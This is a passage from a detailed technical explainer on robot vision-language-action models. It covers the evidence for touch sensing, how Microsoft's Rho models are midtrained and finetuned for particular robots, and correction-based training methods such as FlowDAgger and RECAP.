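Huang and colleagues built Tactile-VLA by finetuning π0. A person who steers a robot remotely usually can't feel what it is touching, so the researchers recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers fitted with touch sensors. Tactile-VLA outputs a target force as well as a target position. If the measured force is too far from the target, a controller moves the gripper slightly to correct it.

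The model learned the words "softly" and "hard" only from demonstrations with a USB plug. When told to insert a charger softly, it pushed with 4.7 newtons, and when told to do it hard, with 9.1. The original π0 pushed harder when told "softly" (6.6 newtons) than when told "hard" (5.7). This is good evidence for connecting touch to the VLM, since the model applied the words' meanings to a new task.

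A version that reasons in writing about its failures was trained to wipe a whiteboard, then tested on wiping chalk off a blackboard, which takes more force. After a first attempt at 3.5 newtons failed, it raised the force to 6.7 newtons. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for the version without written reasoning.

Huang and colleagues did not test their own model with touch switched off, so some of its advantage over π0 may come simply from being able to command a force. Two later teams rebuilt Tactile-VLA for their own robots and found that it did worse than π0.5 without touch. Niu and colleagues measured 15% against 17%, and Yuan and colleagues measured 35.8% against 45.3%. A rebuilt version can be weaker than the original, but the second team presumably knew the method well, because Yang Gao of Tsinghua University worked on both Tactile-VLA and FTP-1.

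The test of VLA-Touch is small but better controlled. Bi and colleagues used a one-armed robot with a camera-based touch sensor on one finger. The unchanged VLA wiped the plate clean in 5 of 20 trials. Adding the controller without touch raised this to 7, and adding touch raised it to 12. By a rough calculation, a gap like that between 7 and 12 would appear about one time in five even if touch made no difference. The result is more convincing because removing touch also cut success by half in two other tasks, placing a cup and peeling a mango.

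Bi and colleagues also used touch to decide what the robot should do. A lidded cup looks the same full or empty, so GPT-4o, which planned the steps, did no better than guessing when it had only the camera image. With a description of the touch readings in words, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 50% with raw images from the touch sensor.

T-Rex provides the strongest evidence that a model can make good use of touch. Niu and colleagues tested it on a two-armed robot with many-jointed hands, in 12 tasks such as moving an egg, opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb. Each task had 16 trials, with partial credit for tasks with several stages. T-Rex averaged 65%, and the best of six other models, EgoScale, averaged 35%.

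That 30-point lead overstates the effect of touch. T-Rex had trained on 100 hours of varied robot demonstrations with touch, while EgoScale had only the demonstrations of the target tasks. Without those 100 hours, T-Rex's score on six of the tasks fell from 65% to 45%. The comparison in the table, where removing touch lowered the score by 23 points, is a better estimate. The effect was largest for pulling out a card, where success fell from 70% to 34%.

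Removing the fast touch loop alone lowered performance by only 5 points, so most of the benefit in these tests came from having touch at all rather than from reacting to it quickly. This is encouraging for Rho-alpha, although a model with two-finger grippers might benefit less than one that has to coordinate ten fingers.

### Why simply adding sensors can backfire

Niu and colleagues also gave π0.5 touch readings without any special design or touch pretraining, and its average score fell from 17% to 6%. Xiang and colleagues note that many teams have found no improvement from adding touch in simple ways. A network that has learned to rely on images may not use the new input, so some developers hide or blur the images during part of the training to make it use touch.

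FTP-1 is an attempt to solve this with more data. Yuan and colleagues collected about 3,000 hours of demonstrations with touch, from 26 sources and 21 kinds of sensor. Each kind of sensor has its own small encoder, which sorts the readings by where they come from, such as the thumb tip or the wrist, and passes them to a shared touch network. Readings from a two-finger gripper are assigned to the thumb and index finger.

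On two physical robots, FTP-1 succeeded in 62.5% of trials and π0.5 in 45.3%. FTP-1's architecture without the touch pretraining succeeded in 41.6%, so the touch network helped only after it had been trained on enough data.

The simulated tests help to separate the effect of touch from the effect of extra data. The ordinary π0.5 scored 49.2%. Extra pretraining on FTP-1's robot demonstrations, without the touch readings, raised its score to 57.0%, and FTP-1 itself scored 66.7%. A little less than half of the total gain came from the additional robot data. The rest probably came mostly from touch, though FTP-1 had also learned from recordings of people, unlike the π0.5 with extra pretraining.

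Yuan and colleagues then sent FTP-1 to two laboratories with sensors it had never trained on. After finetuning with 50 or 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 46.6% of trials, compared with 15.0% for π0.5. When inserting a USB plug, FTP-1 succeeded in 30% of trials and π0.5 in none. Each task had 20 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

They also trained a version that skipped touch during pretraining and added it only during finetuning. On the two insertion tasks, this version scored 37.5 points lower than FTP-1, so it averaged about 5%. π0.5, which doesn't use touch, averaged 12.5% on the same tasks.

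The downloadable Rho models have had no touch pretraining, so a lab that fits touch sensors to its grippers and records 100 demonstrations could easily end up with a worse model. The lab would probably need to add touch earlier, during midtraining. T-Rex first learned touch at a similar stage, from its 100 hours of demonstrations.

### Microsoft's model for heat, sound and radar

Another team, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia, has added senses other than touch to a robot model. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a thermal camera, microphones and a radar that can detect hidden objects.

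Their model selects a sensor to suit the command. Given the command "Pick up the hot mug", it selects the thermal camera and names the mugs as the objects to check. Separate software finds the mugs in the camera image and colours them according to their temperature. The model then receives the coloured picture as an ordinary image, so it needs no new encoder for heat. The team could also create training data with little effort by colouring objects in existing robot videos.

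Liu and colleagues tested the model on a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. Their abstract gives an average success rate of 80.6%, but their results table gives 76.4%, which is the average of the scores for heat (83.3%), sound (58.3%) and radar (87.5%). Both figures are far above the 22.2% that the same model achieved with only a normal camera, which can't show, for example, which mug is hot.

The method suits properties that stay the same while the robot reaches for an object, such as the heat of a mug, which lasts for minutes. But a plug can start to slip between one image and the next, so MuseVLA is a poor guide to how well touch works in Rho-alpha.

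### Why touch data is hard to collect and share

FTP-1's 3,000 hours are less than a third of what π0 trained on, and they are spread over 21 kinds of sensor, an average of about 140 hours each. Cameras on different robots all produce images, but one touch sensor may output three numbers and another a picture of a gel, so a model can't easily learn from both.

*Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (Nazari, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on one sensor can fail on another copy of the same product because of variations in manufacturing. This could be a problem for a company that wants to train one model and install it on 50 robots.

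A sensor's soft surface also degrades as it rubs against objects. Niu and colleagues mention distorted readings and calibration drift, which means a reading that once indicated a light touch may later indicate a firm one. Training by trial and error on a physical robot is especially hard on the sensors, because the robot may bump into things thousands of times. Xiang and colleagues argue that developers should prioritize durability and consistent readings over more detailed signals, since many projects use only a few numbers from a sensor.

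Simulation avoids the wear, but touch is harder to simulate than vision. The software has to calculate how the soft surface deforms and then what the sensor would output. Most robot simulators use simplified contact physics that lacks this detail. Skills that depend mainly on the shape of a contact sometimes transfer to physical robots with little or no adjustment, but slip, friction and exact forces are much harder to simulate accurately. A common solution is to simplify the signal, for example to whether a finger is touching anything. This transfers better but discards information that could help with a plug.

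Microsoft chose to have Rho-alpha learn the details of touch from physical robots rather than depend on accurate simulation. Kolobov told TechTalks that the simulated data only gives the model "a rough prior idea" of what touch and force feedback are like and how they can be useful. This plan is sensible if Microsoft has enough physical touch data, but it hasn't published how much it has.

Some evidence suggests that simulation can do more than that. Xiang and colleagues describe VT-Refine, a system that first learns two-armed assembly from physical demonstrations with touch, then practises in simulation, where it is rewarded only for finishing the task. After this practice, it did significantly better on the physical robot than before. VT-Refine uses a type of sensor that is relatively easy to simulate, so the result may not carry over to the sensors on Rho-alpha.

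### How to test touch in Rho-alpha

The most direct test of whether touch helps would be for Microsoft to train Rho-alpha twice on the same demonstrations, once with the touch readings and once with blanks in their place, and compare the results. Unplugging the sensors from the finished model would not be enough, because a model that has learned to rely on touch may fail badly without it, even if a model trained only on images could do the task well.

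Both versions should start from the same positions, with the same arms, grippers and soft fingertips. The fingertips matter because a rubbery sensor can improve the grip even when switched off. Nobody should help the robot during a trial, unlike in Microsoft's January video of the plug, where a person helped it.

If touch raised success from 42% to 65%, as it did for T-Rex, Microsoft would need about 70 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bagaria and colleagues used 30 trials per task for most of their physical tests of Rho, so they could reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more in a single task.

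Microsoft already has most of what such a test requires. It has fitted touch sensors to UR5e arms and measured how often Rho inserts a plug without touch. It could run half the trials with the socket in view and half with it hidden behind the gripper. If touch helps for the reason Microsoft gives, most of the improvement should appear when the socket is hidden.

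## Adapting the model to one robot and one task

Rho learns from more than a dozen kinds of robot during pretraining, but it needs more training before it can do a particular job on a particular robot. Its competitors have the same problem. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe robot models' performance on unfamiliar tasks as "brittle" and say that even after further training, success rates on realistic tasks are too low for dependable use.

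Even a small change to the robot can cause failures. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that moving a wrist camera by 3 centimetres can halve a model's success rate. Suppose the model has learned that the gripper is lined up with a plug when the plug appears in the middle of the wrist camera's image. If someone remounts the camera 3 centimetres to the left, the plug will appear in the middle when the gripper is 3 centimetres off.

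### Learning the robot first

If a team trained Rho-base, the general model, directly on 150 demonstrations of plug insertion, the model would have to learn both how to insert a plug and how this robot moves. The demonstrations are a poor way to learn how the robot moves, because they show only the movements the task needed. If the plug always started near the middle of the table, they show nothing about what the arms can do at the corners.

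This matters even though Rho outputs gripper positions and leaves the joints to the robot's controller. Near the limit of its reach, an arm can't hold its gripper at every angle. If Rho outputs a pose that the FR3 Duo can't reach, the controller substitutes one that it can, so the gripper doesn't end up where Rho predicted.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore midtrain Rho on many tasks for one robot before it learns the target task. They use the same method as in pretraining, including the occasional batch of image questions. Midtraining is meant to familiarize the model with the robot rather than make it good at any one job. A team can then reuse the midtrained model as the starting point for each new task.

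π0.5 and MolmoAct2 are also trained on one robot after pretraining, but this is the final stage, and the aim is a model that can do new tasks straight away. Fang and colleagues released versions of MolmoAct2 for a Franka arm and for the cheaper SO-100 and SO-101 arms that people can run without further training. *EmbodiedMidtrain* (2026) uses "midtraining" in another sense, to mean extra training for the vision-language model before it learns any movements.

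### How much data midtraining saves

The main test of midtraining used the simulator introduced in *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), which has 50 two-armed tasks and 731 objects. Bagaria and colleagues chose a simulated pair of UR5e arms and midtrained Rho-base on about 23,000 demonstrations of 45 tasks. They held out the other five: hanging a mug, moving a stapler to a pad, placing a burger and fries on a tray, handing over a microphone and stacking three bowls.

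The researchers then finetuned two models on the five held-out tasks, one with midtraining and one without. The full set had 2,750 demonstrations, an average of 550 per task. They ran the comparison with 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this data, training every model for 40,000 updates.

With 25% of the data, or about 138 demonstrations per task, the midtrained model did as well as the model without midtraining did with 50%, or about 275. Midtraining also roughly halved the data needed at the other dataset sizes, until performance levelled off. With 12.5% of the data, the midtrained model did 30% better. The gain shrank as the data grew, probably because enough demonstrations of a task also teach the model how the robot moves. The results were similar when the simulator added clutter, changed the lighting and backgrounds, and varied the table's height by up to 3 centimetres.

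This is good evidence that more data from the same robot helps, but it doesn't show that midtraining has to be a separate stage. The model without midtraining never trained on the 23,000 extra demonstrations, and it had 80,000 fewer updates in total. To test whether the stage needs to be separate, Bagaria and colleagues would have needed a third model trained on the extra demonstrations and the target tasks together.

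They also tested midtraining on a physical FR3 Duo, which had to move a plug from one power strip to another. Rho succeeded in 18 of 30 trials without midtraining, 23 after one round of it and 26 after two. All three versions had the same finetuning.

If midtraining made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 26 would appear by chance about one time in 25, by a rough calculation. A gap like the one between 23 and 26 would appear about half the time, so the test gives little evidence about whether the second round was worthwhile. Much of the improvement came when the plug started in an unusual position, near the edge of what the demonstrations covered, which fits the argument about reach.

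The model that scored 18 had already been trained on recordings from the same robot, the FR3 Duo, during Rho's pretraining. The RoboTwin test is a better guide for someone whose robot was not in the pretraining data, although that data did include the UR AI Trainer, which has the same UR5e arms as the RoboTwin robot but different grippers.

### The three robots

Microsoft midtrained its three robot-specific versions of Rho on similar amounts of physical data but very different numbers of tasks.

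| | YAM Box | UR AI Trainer | FR3 Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms in Microsoft's setup | Two YAM arms, 6 joints each | Two UR5e arms | Two FR3 arms, 7 joints each |
| Commands per second | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Physical midtraining data | 289 hours | About 260 hours | About 280 hours |
| Families of tasks | 65 | 28 | 19 |
| Examples | Loading batteries, folding clothes | Routing cables, packing tools | Pouring, plugging cables into computers |

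The YAM Box is an enclosed workstation with its own small computer. I2RT's *YAM Box* documentation gives a starting price of $3,500 but lists software support as still to come. Microsoft's team built its own software for the robot.

The UR AI Trainer is for companies that want to record demonstrations on the same kind of arm they use in production. Like ALOHA, it has leader and follower arms. The person moving the leaders feels the forces on the followers, and the system records motion, force and images. Universal Robots (2026) launched it in March with UR7e follower arms. Microsoft used UR5e arms, so a buyer should check how closely the two arms match.

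Franka Robotics' *FR3 Duo* page still labels the robot a prototype and gives prices only on request. Each arm can reach 855 millimetres and carry 3 kilograms. An optional kit adds Robotiq grippers, two RealSense wrist cameras and a ZED head camera, which is close to Microsoft's setup.

### From download to a working task

For any of these robots, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. On one of the three robots, this should be the matching midtrained model. On any other, it is Rho-base.
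2. Mount one fixed camera and one on each wrist, as close as possible to their positions in the midtraining data.
3. Convert the robot's recordings to Rho's action format and make sure its controller can follow gripper positions.
4. Record demonstrations of the target task.
5. Finetune the model on those demonstrations alone.
6. Test it from many starting positions, without helping it.

In the second step, both the cameras and the arms have to match. The spacing between a YAM Box's arms is adjustable, and Microsoft's were 589 millimetres apart. If a camera can't go in the right place, software may help. *AnyCamVLA* describes a system that redraws the camera's images, 30 a second, as they would look from the original position. In simulation, camera shifts of up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees then caused little loss of performance.

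A less obvious problem in the third step is the scale of the numbers. If the robot's software converts Rho's output with the wrong scale, a movement of 5 centimetres can come out as 2. In its guide to finetuning π0.5 on a different arm, the robotics software project RobotIO tells users to keep the scale from the original training. Bagaria and colleagues instead calculated a new scale for each task from its demonstrations. Either method can work as long as training and operation use the same scale.

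For the fourth step, Bagaria and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations for stacking and unstacking tumblers, 150 for the plug and 300 for putting test tubes into a rack and taking them out. *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation* (2026) warns that a small set of demonstrations can produce an unreliable model if it covers too many conditions, contrary to the usual advice to vary conditions as much as possible. With 150 demonstrations, a team could record two from each of 75 starting positions or ten from each of 15. Using fewer positions gives the model more to learn from at each one but leaves larger gaps between them. A midtrained model should handle those gaps better because it has already learned more about how the arms move.

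Finetuning is a much smaller job than midtraining. These are the settings for the FR3 Duo:

| | Midtraining | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 280 hours, plus image questions | About 100 to 300 demonstrations |
| Nvidia B200 processors | 8 | 4 |
| Updates | 165,000 | 50,000 |
| Examples per robot update | 1,024 | 64 |
| Learning rate, vision-language part | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate, action expert | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

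The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights. In finetuning, Bagaria and colleagues dropped both earlier protections for Phi-Phy: the very low learning rate and the image questions. If a plug demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 150 demonstrations contain 135,000 moments, and the model trains on each moment about 24 times.

This suits a robot that will only insert plugs. It is riskier for one that must also do other things, because full finetuning can weaken what a model learned earlier, as *PriorVLA* (2026) points out. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) proposes a simple remedy. Before finetuning, the pretrained model attempts its old tasks on the new robot, and the software records the movements the model generates. The team then mixes these recordings with the new demonstrations. Most of the attempts on a physical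 robot failed, yet training on them preserved old skills and improved performance on the new tasks. Bagaria and colleagues did not report trying this with Rho.

A team with several tasks can also train one model on all of them, as Bagaria and colleagues did with the BusyBox. For the FR3 Duo and UR AI Trainer, they trained a separate model for each family of tasks.

### When midtraining is worth the work

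An owner of one of the three robots does not have to do the midtraining and has little reason to start from Rho-base. The decision is harder for the owner of a different robot, who may have to record the midtraining data.

Suppose each task needs 150 demonstrations with midtraining and, going by the RoboTwin result, 300 without it. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds, which was the time limit in the FR3 Duo tests, the recording time would be:

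| | One task | Twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune Rho-base directly | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Finetune a downloaded midtrained model | 1.25 hours | 25 hours |
| Record 280 hours for midtraining, then finetune | 281.25 hours | 305 hours |

Midtraining takes 280 hours of recording and saves an hour and a quarter per task, so it isn't worth doing for one task. Over twenty tasks it saves 25 hours, and the owner would need about 224 tasks to save the full 280. The RoboTwin numbers give a similar result: 23,000 midtraining demonstrations saved about 138 per task, so it would take about 167 tasks to save as many demonstrations as midtraining used. These figures leave out the time spent putting objects back, which adds to the work with or without midtraining.

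Longer tasks don't change the conclusion much. To break even over twenty tasks, midtraining would have to save 14 hours of recording on each. But midtraining may well help less on a task that needs 28 hours of demonstrations without it.

Saving 150 demonstrations could still be worth many hours of practice with cheap objects if each demonstration uses up an expensive part or requires a specialist. Midtraining could also be worthwhile if someone else has already recorded the data. Fang and colleagues released 720 hours of demonstrations from their two-armed YAM setup, which could suit someone with similar arms. Universal Robots and Scale AI said in March that they would release a large industrial dataset later in 2026.

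For most owners with twenty tasks, the best plan is probably to reuse their own demonstrations. They could finetune Rho-base directly on the first ten tasks, which takes 25 hours of recording, then midtrain on that data before starting the other ten. If this worked as well as Microsoft's midtraining, it would save 12.5 hours of recording on the remaining tasks and require only extra computing time. It is unknown whether 25 hours is enough, because Bagaria and colleagues varied the number of midtraining rounds but not the amount of data.

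Other groups are trying to reduce the need for robot demonstrations. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) train a model on both human and robot demonstrations. The two kinds don't have to show matching movements, and human demonstrations are much easier to record. This could help the owner of an unusual robot, but it still requires some robot data.

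*RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt a model, without demonstrations, to a robot that hangs from cables. The model learned by trial and error, with rewards calculated from a simulator. The robot began to respond to instructions but could not handle objects reliably, so the researchers recommend the method only as a first stage.

### How adaptation fails

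A robot may work well in the middle of the table and fail at the edges, and the average success rate can hide this. If a quarter of the trials start near the edge, a model that succeeds in all of the central trials and 20% of the edge trials still scores 80%. If the team records the starting position of every trial, it can see the pattern and then add demonstrations from the weak area or correct the robot there.

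Other failures happen in the last few centimetres of a task. When stacking tumblers, Rho completed 85.8% of the stages on average but finished the whole task in 70% of trials. Many of the failed attempts probably reached the final stages, where the tumblers have to line up. Unstacking was easier for every model tested because it leaves more room for error. In the toolbox task, the lid won't close unless the tray lines up with the sides of the box, so a small early error may not become obvious until two stages later.

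Where a model fails shows which part of the task needs more demonstrations. Bagaria and colleagues had Rho put small electronic components into a tray. The components were about 1.5 inches long, and the surface that the robot could grip was about the size of its fingertips. Rho failed more often while picking up a component, whereas π0.5 tended to fail while placing it. The two models completed nearly the same share of the stages (82.5% for Rho and 80.8% for π0.5), so a team that looked only at task progress would miss this difference.

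If a camera has moved, the gripper will probably miss in a consistent direction, even in places where it used to succeed. A scaling mistake makes movements too long or too short from the first trial. Recording more demonstrations is the wrong remedy for either problem, so the hardware and software are worth checking first.

With too few demonstrations per condition, the model's performance may vary widely between training runs. If a team trains the model twice on the same data and one version works much better than the other, the good result was partly luck.

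Loss of earlier skills is easy to miss because the robot may still perform the target task perfectly. It might insert a plug when told to "insert the plug" but fail when told to "connect the adapter", or it might start inserting plugs whatever the command. Anyone who needs a robot to follow several commands should test each one in different wordings after finetuning.

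## Teaching the robot by correcting it

After finetuning, Rho can still fail when an object starts in an unusual place, such as near the edge of the table. A team could record more demonstrations there. The team could also let the robot try the task, take over when the robot goes wrong, and train the model on the correction. Bagaria and colleagues did this for two tasks on a physical robot, with 15 corrected attempts at each.

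### Why good demonstrations aren't enough

Predicting movements in chunks gives a robot's small errors fewer chances to build up, but they still can. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much they can build up. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, and a network gets 1% of them wrong in situations like those in its training data. If it stayed in such situations, it would average one mistake per attempt. But a mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions, which here gives 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every decision could be wrong.

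More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to imitate a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Recording more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and showed little about recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a program imitated a near-perfect player that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. When the program was in control, Mario often got stuck right against obstacles.

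Their remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the program on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program take control, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again on everything.
5. Repeat from the second step.

After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also proved that with DAgger, mistakes can grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, if the expert can recover quickly from the program's errors.

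The third step is awkward with a robot arm, because the expert has to specify movements without seeing their effects. *HG-DAgger* (2018), where "HG" stands for "human-gated", describes a more practical version. A person watches the robot, takes full control when it gets into trouble and hands control back once it is safe. The software records the person's actions only during these takeovers.

### Turning a correction into starting noise

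Bagaria and colleagues used FlowDAgger to teach Rho from the corrections without changing any of its 5.2 billion parameters. Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *FlowDAgger*, two months before Rho came out. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, and several, including Michael Murray, also worked on Rho.

FlowDAgger relies on the fact that different starting noise can lead Rho's action expert to a different movement. It adds a small network, the latent policy, that chooses the noise. On the FR3 Duo, a correction works like this:

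1. The operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse with a knob that can move and turn in every direction, and steers the gripper.
2. The software collects the movements that the robot actually made into chunks of 16.
3. For each chunk, it runs the frozen action expert backwards to find starting noise that would have produced those movements.
4. It runs the action expert forwards from that noise as a check. If the result differs too much from the recorded chunk, it discards the example.
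5. It trains the latent policy to output that noise in similar situations.

From then on, the latent policy's output replaces the random noise. The latent policy has three layers and reuses Phi-Phy's output, so it doesn't need its own image encoder. It also receives the arms' positions, and it outputs 512 numbers, 32 for each movement in the chunk.

As a simplified example, suppose a movement is a single number, and in a certain situation the action expert turns noise z into the movement G(z) = 0.5z + 0.3. Random noise is centred on 0, so the movements are centred on 0.3. The operator corrects the movement to 0.7. The software solves 0.5z + 0.3 = 0.7 and gets z = 0.8. Once the latent policy has learned to output 0.8 in this situation, the robot makes the corrected movement without any change to G.

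Rho's latent policy can only output numbers between −3 and 3, so the movement in this example has to be between −1.2 and 1.8. A correction of 2.3 would need z = 4, so the closest the robot can get is 1.8, however often the operator repeats the correction. The limit makes sense because random noise falls outside that range only about 0.3% of the time, so the action expert has had very little training there.

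FlowDAgger can get Rho to choose better among movements it can already generate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a task that needs a movement far outside that range may require more data or training the model itself.

### Running the action expert backwards

The real action expert has no simple formula to solve, so the software undoes its ten steps one at a time. To undo a step, it adds back the tenth of the velocity that the step subtracted. But the velocity depends on the numbers before the step, which the software hasn't computed yet.

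The software solves this by guessing the earlier number and then improving the guess. Suppose the velocity is always twice the current number, and a step ended at 0.8. The number before the step was 1, because 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The software starts with 0.8 as its guess, which gives a velocity of 1.6. Adding a tenth of that to 0.8 gives 0.96. Calculating the velocity from 0.96 and again adding a tenth of it to 0.8 gives 0.992, and another round gives 0.9984. Bagaria and colleagues used three of these refinements per step on the FR3 Duo and five in simulation.

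Murray and colleagues found that stopping at the first estimate, though faster, can lower the robot's success rate. On a simulated assembly task, π0.5 succeeded in 64% of trials before any corrections. Success fell to 59% when they trained the latent policy on noise from a single backward pass, but rose to 87% with five refinements per step.

### What the corrections achieved

Bagaria and colleagues started with two versions of Rho for the FR3 Duo, each finetuned on 150 demonstrations of one task. They chose ten difficult starting configurations for each task, with objects at the edge of the workspace or turned in unusual ways, and ran three trials from each. They then corrected the robot during 15 further attempts per task and repeated the test.

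| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-tube assembly | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 56.7% | 81.7% |
| Plug insertion | 20 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |

These are large gains for so little extra data. By a rough calculation, if corrections made no difference, a gap as large as the one for plug insertion would appear by chance about one time in 50, and one as large as the gap for test tubes even less often.

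But the researchers tested the robot from the same ten configurations the corrections came from. Over 15 attempts, the operator had corrected it once or twice from each on average. The result is useful to a company that knows where its robot fails and wants to fix those cases. It doesn't show that the corrections help anywhere else, and Bagaria and colleagues did not report how the corrected models performed from ordinary starting positions.

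Bagaria and colleagues trained the latent policy first and then tested a fixed checkpoint without human help, so the robot also wasn't learning during a task. The experiments therefore don't support Microsoft's stronger wording about Rho-alpha on Azure.

They also tested FlowDAgger in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They gave Rho little training on these so that it had room to improve, then chose six difficult tasks. For each, they ran 50 attempts in which a program that knew the exact position of every object took over at a random moment and finished the task. Average success rose from 57.5% to 73.3%. It rose most on the assembly task, from 45% to 78%, and least on the basketball task, from 55% to 61%.

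A program that never makes a mistake is easier to learn from than a tired operator. But the program took over at random instead of when the robot needed help, so some of its corrections were probably wasted.

### Is the noise the right thing to train?

Bagaria and colleagues did not compare FlowDAgger with other ways of improving Rho, but Murray and colleagues made that comparison with π0.5, giving each method 50 extra attempts or demonstrations per task on 12 Meta-World tasks. In a separate test, they trained π0.5 only on using a hammer and then measured how well it still did five other tasks.

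| Method | What it trains | What it learns from | Success on 12 tasks | Success on five other tasks after hammer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | Nothing | Nothing | 53% | 96% |
| Ordinary finetuning | The whole model | Demonstrations | 71% | 2% |
| LoRA-DAgger | A small set of added weights | Corrections | 68% | 30% |
| Residual-DAgger | A network that adjusts finished movements | Corrections | 64% | 69% |
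| DSRL | A network that chooses the noise | Success or failure | 55% | Not reported |
| FlowDAgger | A network that chooses the noise | Corrections | 78% | 88% |

FlowDAgger did best on eight of the 12 tasks. LoRA-DAgger and Residual-DAgger also learned from corrections but improved less, which suggests that much of FlowDAgger's advantage comes from training the noise. Residual-DAgger can adjust a movement in any way, even into one π0.5 would never make. On two tasks it improved at first and then became worse than the original model. FlowDAgger can't make that kind of error, because every movement still comes from the original action expert.

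*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced DSRL, the method most similar to FlowDAgger. DSRL also chooses the noise for a frozen model, but it finds good noise by trial and error. Fifty attempts gave it 50 results, each a success or a failure, while a single correction shows the robot what to do at every moment. The comparison is fair for a team that can run only 50 attempts, but it gives little indication of how well DSRL would do with thousands.

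On physical robots, Murray and colleagues used between 5 and 20 corrected attempts on each of eight tasks. Average success was 48% before the corrections, 65% with ordinary finetuning and 77% with FlowDAgger. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13% to 80% after ten corrected attempts. Ordinary finetuning reached 63% on that task and did slightly better than FlowDAgger at stacking Jenga blocks (90% against 86%). Plug insertion improved only from 60% to 72% after 20 corrected attempts, a much smaller gain than Rho's on its hard configurations.

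FlowDAgger also needs little memory. Training the latent policy for π0.5 took about 8 gigabytes, no more than running the model, so a single consumer graphics card is enough. Rho is larger and would need somewhat more.

The method does not depend on a VLM. Murray and colleagues also used it with Cosmos-Policy, which is built on a video model, and raised its average success rate on seven tasks from 53% to 74%. If Microsoft moves Rho to a video model, it could probably keep using the method.

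### Retraining the whole model

Physical Intelligence took a more ambitious approach with π∗0.6, a later relative of π0.5. Its method, RECAP, trains the entire model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025).

To learn from a failed attempt, the software has to work out which parts of the attempt were good. A second network, the value function, estimates from the images how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it estimates 200 steps. Fifty steps later, it should estimate 150 if the robot is making normal progress. If it estimates 100, the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it estimates 190, the robot is 40 steps behind, perhaps because it dropped something.

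The software compares this gain or loss with a threshold for the task and labels each movement "positive" or "negative". The model trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot is working, the software instructs the model to produce positive movements. This method resembles labelling mistakes in demonstrations, except that a network supplies the labels.

Each round of RECAP takes far more robot time than FlowDAgger. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. If every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit, one round would take 160 hours. People also had to judge whether each attempt succeeded and put the objects back. With FlowDAgger, fifteen attempts at plugging something in, at 30 seconds each, take less than eight minutes.

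But RECAP can improve things that are hard to improve through corrections. It more than doubled the number of espressos the robot successfully made per hour and the number of items it successfully folded from a varied load of laundry, and cut failures roughly in half. In another test, the robot kept folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

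Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, since taking over from the robot disrupts the task and people are inconsistent. A person can step in when the robot drops a plug but will rarely show it how to work slightly faster throughout. This applies to FlowDAgger too, since an operator who steers slowly with a 3D mouse gives Rho slow movements to copy.

Reward-driven learning doesn't require a large model. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network for each task, usually starting with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practised for one to two and a half hours while a person corrected it. The only reward came from a separate network that used camera images to classify whether the robot had succeeded.

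The resulting robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as assembling a computer motherboard, and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data. This method could well be a better choice than Rho for one precise job that never changes, but each network can do only the task it was trained on.

| | FlowDAgger | RECAP | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
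| What it can learn | Better choices among movements the model can already generate | New movements, greater speed and avoiding specific mistakes | One precise task, at high speed |
| Data per task in the tests | 5 to 50 corrected attempts | 300 to 960 attempts per round | 20 to 30 demonstrations, then 1 to 2.5 hours of practice |
| What it trains | A small added network | The whole model and a value function | A small network for each task |
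| What it may forget | Some other tasks while the latent policy is on | Skills from earlier training | Nothing, because it has no earlier robot skills |

A company with many robots can divide the practice among them. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes improving one model with attempts and corrections from a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The model averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including some that take three to five minutes.

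### What the model may forget

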